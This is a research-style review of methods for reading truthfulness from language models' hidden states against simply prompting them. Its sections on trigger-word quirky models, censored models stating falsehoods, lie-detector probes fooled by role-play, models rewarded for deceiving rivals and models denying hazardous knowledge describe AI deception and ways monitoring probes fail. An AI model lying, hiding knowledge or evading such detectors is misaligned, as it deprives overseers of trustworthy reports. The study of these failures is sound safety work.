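Access to labels should be equal. The right opponent for a probe depends on how many labels it used:

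| Labels available | Way of asking | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | zero-shot, with a threshold set without labels | trained and oriented without labels |
| A handful | the same examples in the prompt | trained on those examples |
| About 100 | template and threshold chosen on them | trained on them, with the layer also chosen on them |
| Thousands | fine-tuned on them, then asked | trained on them |

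The last two rows are useful for deciding how best to use labels. To judge hidden knowledge, readers also need the zero-shot score next to them, because fine-tuning can add abilities the original model lacked.

If the probe's threshold is fitted to labelled questions, the baseline's should be fitted to the same questions, for example by Platt scaling, so that both are corrected for bias. This also makes the comparison of their confidence calibration fair. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so comparing the two methods' AUROCs shows how much of the probe's lead is not due to thresholds.

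The experimenter should test the probe and the zero-shot answer on the same several templates and report the average and spread for both. If the experimenter picks the best template or layer, they should do so using questions outside the test set. Testing the probe on bare statements too would show whether its accuracy depends on the instruction.

The results should include the questions on which the probe and the prompted answer disagree, as well as the two accuracies. Suppose that on 400 questions the probe alone is right on 60 and the prompted answer alone on 44. The probe leads by 16/400, or 4 points, with a standard error of about (√104)/400, or 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Of the 60 questions that only the probe got right, the ones most worth examining for hidden knowledge are those where both were confident. The experimenter should also count the reverse cases,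 where the probe was confidently wrong and the model confidently right, since a probe that is often confidently wrong will sometimes be confidently right by luck.

Finally, the test should include subjects, question types and wordings that were absent from the probe's training data. A zero-shot prompt has no training set to overfit, so its accuracy on this new material is the baseline the probe has to beat. If the probe's lead over the prompt disappears there, as it did for the probe trained only on TruthfulQA, the probe probably learned patterns specific to its training dataset.

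## When answers follow something other than the truth

Even when the prompt is clear and the threshold is well chosen, a model may answer wrongly because something other than the truth, such as a popular belief or an opinion quoted in the prompt, makes the wrong answer likely. Cases like these were the original reason for reading answers from hidden states. Probes are more accurate than prompting in some of them, but the same influence often misleads the probe too.

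### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often models repeat human misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories such as health and law. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. The paper suggests that larger models may repeat more human errors because they have learned their training text better, or that the questions may exploit some other weakness of large models.

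The trend has since reversed. By 2025, when the benchmark's creators published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often scored highest. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human score on the revised version. Well-known misconceptions are therefore a much smaller problem for strong models than they were in 2021, although some of the improvement may come from training on the benchmark, which is public.

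The benchmark's true answers can also often be identified without the questions, which matters for probes. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The revised version pairs one true answer with one false answer, which prevents tricks such as picking the odd one out. But Namjoo and colleagues could still identify the true answer 68.9% of the time from six features of its wording, again without the question. The most useful feature was the number of negations. True answers are more likely to open with a negation, as expected in a set of questions about myths, where the true answer is often a denial.

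A probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn this pattern instead of the truth. Namjoo and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of several models, using either all 790 pairs or a cleaned set of 476 pairs in which the six features carried almost no information. They then tested the probes on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges, and on 131 pairs with natural wording. Guessing would score 50%:

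| Model | Reversed cues, trained on all pairs | Reversed cues, trained on cleaned pairs | Natural wording, all pairs | Natural wording, cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B chose the false answer almost three times out of four when the cues pointed that way. This may also explain why Liu, Chen and colleagues' probe beat asking the model directly by 19 points on TruthfulQA but lost to it elsewhere. BoolQ is a safer dataset for comparing the two methods, since the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.525 there, which is close to chance.

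### An opinion in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested how a character's opinion affects probes, but not prompted answers. Canavan and colleagues tested both, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Each prompt contained a GSM8K maths problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. It ended with "I think this claim is". Besides the zero-shot prompt, the researchers tried two that began with solved examples, labelled either at random or by bootstrapping. The probes included CCS, PCA and one trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The last probe tests whether labels from an easy task help on a harder one.

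The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor gives a final answer that matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In separate tests, they changed the punctuation or the tense of one solution instead:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution | most methods lost more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | most methods stayed within 5 points |
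| One solution is in the past or future tense | most methods stayed within 2 points |

The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed the professor would score 50%. Suppose a method scores 80% without the opinion, and follows the professor on a share s of the questions when the opinion is included. Its accuracy then falls by s × (80 − 50) points, so a 10-point drop means that it follows the professor on a third of the questions. This is hard to see from the average accuracy, but it would be clear if accuracy were reported separately for questions the professor gets right and questions the professor gets wrong.

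Some of this deference may be reasonable. The added sentence begins "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", and the model later has to continue the phrase "I think this claim is". A base model predicts how the text continues, and someone who had just written that first sentence would probably agree with the professor. The situation is different for an instruction-tuned model that receives the opinion from a user and replies in its own turn, and Canavan and colleagues didn't test one.

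An experimenter can measure the effect of an opinion by asking the question twice, once with the opinion in favour of the claim and once with it against. If the opinion shifts the margin by the same amount in either direction, half the sum of the two margins is the model's own evidence and half their difference is the opinion's effect. For example, invented margins of +1.4 and −0.6 give evidence of +0.4 and an effect of 1.0, so the opinion decides the answer. Deleting the opinion is simpler where possible, but a long document may contain many opinions that nobody has marked.

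### Political leaning and toxicity

The distracting feature can also be part of the text being judged. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a set of political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. They also labelled each statement's political stance, which was uncorrelated with accuracy in their data. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched stance better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers, including those from zero-shot prompting, still matched stance better than accuracy.

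The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions. These ensembles did not help on a second dataset, where the task was to say whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

The LIAR result has two possible explanations. Canavan and colleagues think the model represents the accuracy of the statements but represents their politics more strongly. Alternatively, an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to judge whether many of the statements are true, so even a slight association between political side and "True" would decide its answers. Testing only statements whose facts the model can supply when asked an open question would help to distinguish these explanations. Under either one, agreement between a probe and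 a prompted answer is weak evidence that both are right, because both can follow the same feature instead of the truth.

### Detecting malicious commands

In one of Canavan and colleagues' tests, a probe trained only on number comparisons clearly outperformed zero-shot prompting on Llama 3.1 70B. The task was to rank sequences of ten computer commands by whether they were malicious, and the prompt asked whether the sequence looked suspicious. Prompting had an AUROC no higher than 0.75 with either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. The probe reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

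Answer bias can't explain a lead in AUROC, but the prompt might, because it used the chat markers of the instruction-tuned Llama models, which a base model hasn't been trained to follow. A method could also score higher by recognising the style of a weaker model, which wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and no steps in the malicious ones. The lead is worth following up with an instruction-tuned model and cleaner data before anyone treats it as evidence of hidden knowledge.

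CCS and PCA need a training set, and neither exceeded 0.75 when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, as they might be in practice. The zero-shot prompt uses no training set, so such an imbalance doesn't affect it.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

Researchers can deliberately train a model to give answers that differ from what its hidden states encode. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes how linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers on prompts with it.

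In this setup the probe beats the zero-shot baseline because training has made the baseline wrong. The result shows that a model's output can be reliably false even when the correct answer can be read from its activations. But the errors depend on one word, and an experimenter who knew this could delete "Bob" and ask again, so the probe is valuable only when the trigger is unknown. Implanted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect, which is why later work looked for models that withhold facts without researchers having made them do so.

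### Censored models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models from Chinese developers, which are trained to avoid topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the facts. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. They then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, score two Qwen3 models' replies against those facts.

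They then tested which methods could distinguish the truthful replies from the untruthful ones. The simplest was to show the censored model its own reply, presented as another model's, and ask it to judge the factual accuracy. They compared this with linear probes trained on 306 pairs of examples in which the model was told to be either factual or false. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on truthful replies with its accuracy on untruthful ones, so a bias toward one verdict could not inflate the score.

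Asking the model scored close to GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model doing the same job. The probes did worse than asking on Qwen3-32B and about as well on the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, even though the researchers chose the probes' instructions and layers based on their performance on evaluation data. The probes need less computation, since the prompted judge often has to write a long reply first. GPT-4.1 mini is an imperfect upper bound because it also supplied the answers from which the researchers took their list of facts.

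The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked directly whether it had made inaccurate or biased statements in its last response, Qwen3-32B still did well but falsely accused itself more often. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. An experimenter who tried only this wording would have concluded that the smaller model could not recognise its own falsehoods, and a probe would have appeared to reveal something hidden.

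Better prompting also drew out the facts themselves. One effective method dropped the chat template and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" replies after a censored one. Another put 16 questions with truthful answers earlier in the prompt. Even unrelated chat exchanges helped, so the examples may work mainly by disrupting the trained refusals. After fine-tuning on general honesty data that included nothing about the censored topics, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 73% of the facts over ten replies, up from 26%.

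The two prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed all the falsehoods. Letting the Qwen3 models reason first made little difference to their honesty. These results come from open questions rather than yes/no margins, but they show that a low score from one prompt can greatly understate how much a censored model will reveal under a different prompt.

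### Lie-detecting probes under role-play

A model may contradict what it would normally say because it is censored or because it is playing a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer yes/no questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The models also answered as an ordinary assistant, so each false reply could be paired with a true one.

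The researchers then tested probes from earlier studies in two ways. In the first, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the character's prompt. In the second, both replies followed the character's prompt, which removed that clue.

Three further tests set the truth against something that usually accompanies it. One used misleading examples to make the false answer more likely than the true one. Another stated that the character believed the false answer. In the third, the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. For example, if the model had to answer in square brackets, the true answer to "What is 7+6?" appeared as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]". These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 means that the probe ranked the false answers as more truthful:

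| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Same character's prompt | False answer likelier | Character believes it | False answer obeys the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
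| the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include yes/no questions where the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since those tests check for patterns its training was designed to remove. The result with the character's prompt is more informative. Other confounding patterns probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the last three tests but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

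Asking a plain question would have been a strong baseline here. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so asking again in a fresh conversation would have given the right answer nearly every time. That accuracy results from how they selected the questions and is little evidence about real use. Still, if someone can turn a suspicious reply into a yes/no question, asking the same model without the character should come before using a probe.

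### A probe that tracks the prescribed answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe can score far below chance while the truth remains readable. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe only on conversations with allies. On all of these, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With a rival they are opposites, and therefore

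AUROC as a detector of the truth + AUROC as a detector of the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu compared such probes with ones trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label throughout. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit in conversations with rivals, at the last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
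| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gives rivals the same answer every time | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

A probe trained on both kinds of conversation finds the truth every time, even though the score of 0.006 makes it look as though the model has hidden or lost it. That probe had about twice as many examples and needed labels for deceptive conversations, and such labels may not exist in practice. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. The results therefore don't show that a probe could find a truth the model had worked out for itself.

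Retraining the probe for each prompt can also wrongly suggest that some wordings reverse the representation. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. On the rival conversations, probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on one reference wording ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On the wording with the largest gap, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both had been perfect on new conversations with allies. Experimenters who compare a probe across templates should report results for both the retrained and fixed probes.

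Something similar may explain a result in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which trained probes on examples of lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's replies to questions about whether it knew how to do something hazardous. Some replies denied knowledge that the model had shown elsewhere. A logistic regression probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another. A probe that read the hidden states after a follow-up question, and was trained and tested on separate halves of the same dataset, reached 0.94 and 0.95. Safety training may favour such denials, so a probe that tracks compliance would tend to rate them as honest.

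Neither study contradicts the success with quirky models, where probes trained only on truthful answers did transfer to false ones. But an experimenter can't predict from a probe's success on truthful answers whether it will transfer, and needs some labelled false answers to find out.

### Questions without a yes or a no

A forced choice between "Yes" and "No" has no place for questions that lack a factual answer, or that the prompt doesn't contain enough information to settle. Ideally the margin would be close to zero on such questions. Canavan and colleagues checked this by mixing proposed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They used Llama 3.1 70B and measured

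relative confidence = ½ V(maths) / [½ V(maths) + ½ V(politics) + ¼ d²]

V is the variance of a method's scores on each kind of question, and d is the difference between the two average scores. The result approaches 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average maths score, and it is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The result was below 0.6 for every method without labels for the task, including zero-shot prompting. If d is zero, a result below 0.6 means the standard deviation of the political scores is at least 82% of that of the maths scores. So a large margin doesn't show that a question has a factual answer.

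The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but marked all the politically liberal answers as correct (summarised in Canavan et al., *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). A probe trained on labelled data to score value judgements at one half did much better, but it may only have recognised the topic, because the maths and political texts are so different. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about invented places are a harder test.

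Letting the model decline to answer is an obvious remedy, but it can lower accuracy on answerable questions. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), a hint that questions might be unanswerable helped models identify the ones that were, with a mostly small loss on the answerable ones. Ling, Liu and colleagues found a much larger loss on logic puzzles in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026). They gave three commercial models 500 true/false questions from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO, all with definite answers, and then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. The extra option changed little on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

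Ling and colleagues count every "Unknown" as an error. Dividing the correct answers by the share of questions the model did answer gives a different picture, shown in the last column:

| Model | Dataset | True or false only | With "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
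| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 92.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 93.6% |

In all six cases, when the models could choose "Unknown", the answers they still gave were more accurate than their forced answers. They tended to choose "Unknown" on questions they would otherwise have got wrong, so choosing it indicated uncertainty.

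Ling and colleagues stress that the models could often answer the questions they had declined. When forced to choose between true and false on those questions, the models were right about 66% of the time, but guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then k + ½(1 − k) = 0.66, so k = 0.32. By this simple estimate, the models could work out about a third of the declined questions, and declining the others was reasonable.

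Other results do support the claim that merely offering the option makes models more likely to abstain. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Models also often abstained on easy problems that took only one to three steps. In the Gemma 4 family, larger instruction-tuned models abstained less than smaller ones, while larger base models abstained more, so the gap between the two types narrowed with size.

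To see where the abstention arises, Ling and colleagues used a logit lens on Olmo-3-7B, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Adding "Unknown" as an option raised its probability mainly in the later layers, and the increase was largest after supervised instruction tuning. They conclude that the later layers override a correct answer. But the published curves show the probability of "Unknown", and they differ little between the questions the model declined and those it got wrong without the option. A better test would train a probe on the declined questions and compare its accuracy with the 66% the models reach when forced to choose.

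An "Unknown" option changes what a yes/no baseline measures. It can also change the answer bias, since Song and colleagues found that models used it mostly in place of "No". An experimenter who adds it should also run the two-option version on the same questions. They can then compare a probe that always answers with the model's forced choices, or with its voluntary answers on only the questions where it answered "Yes" or "No".
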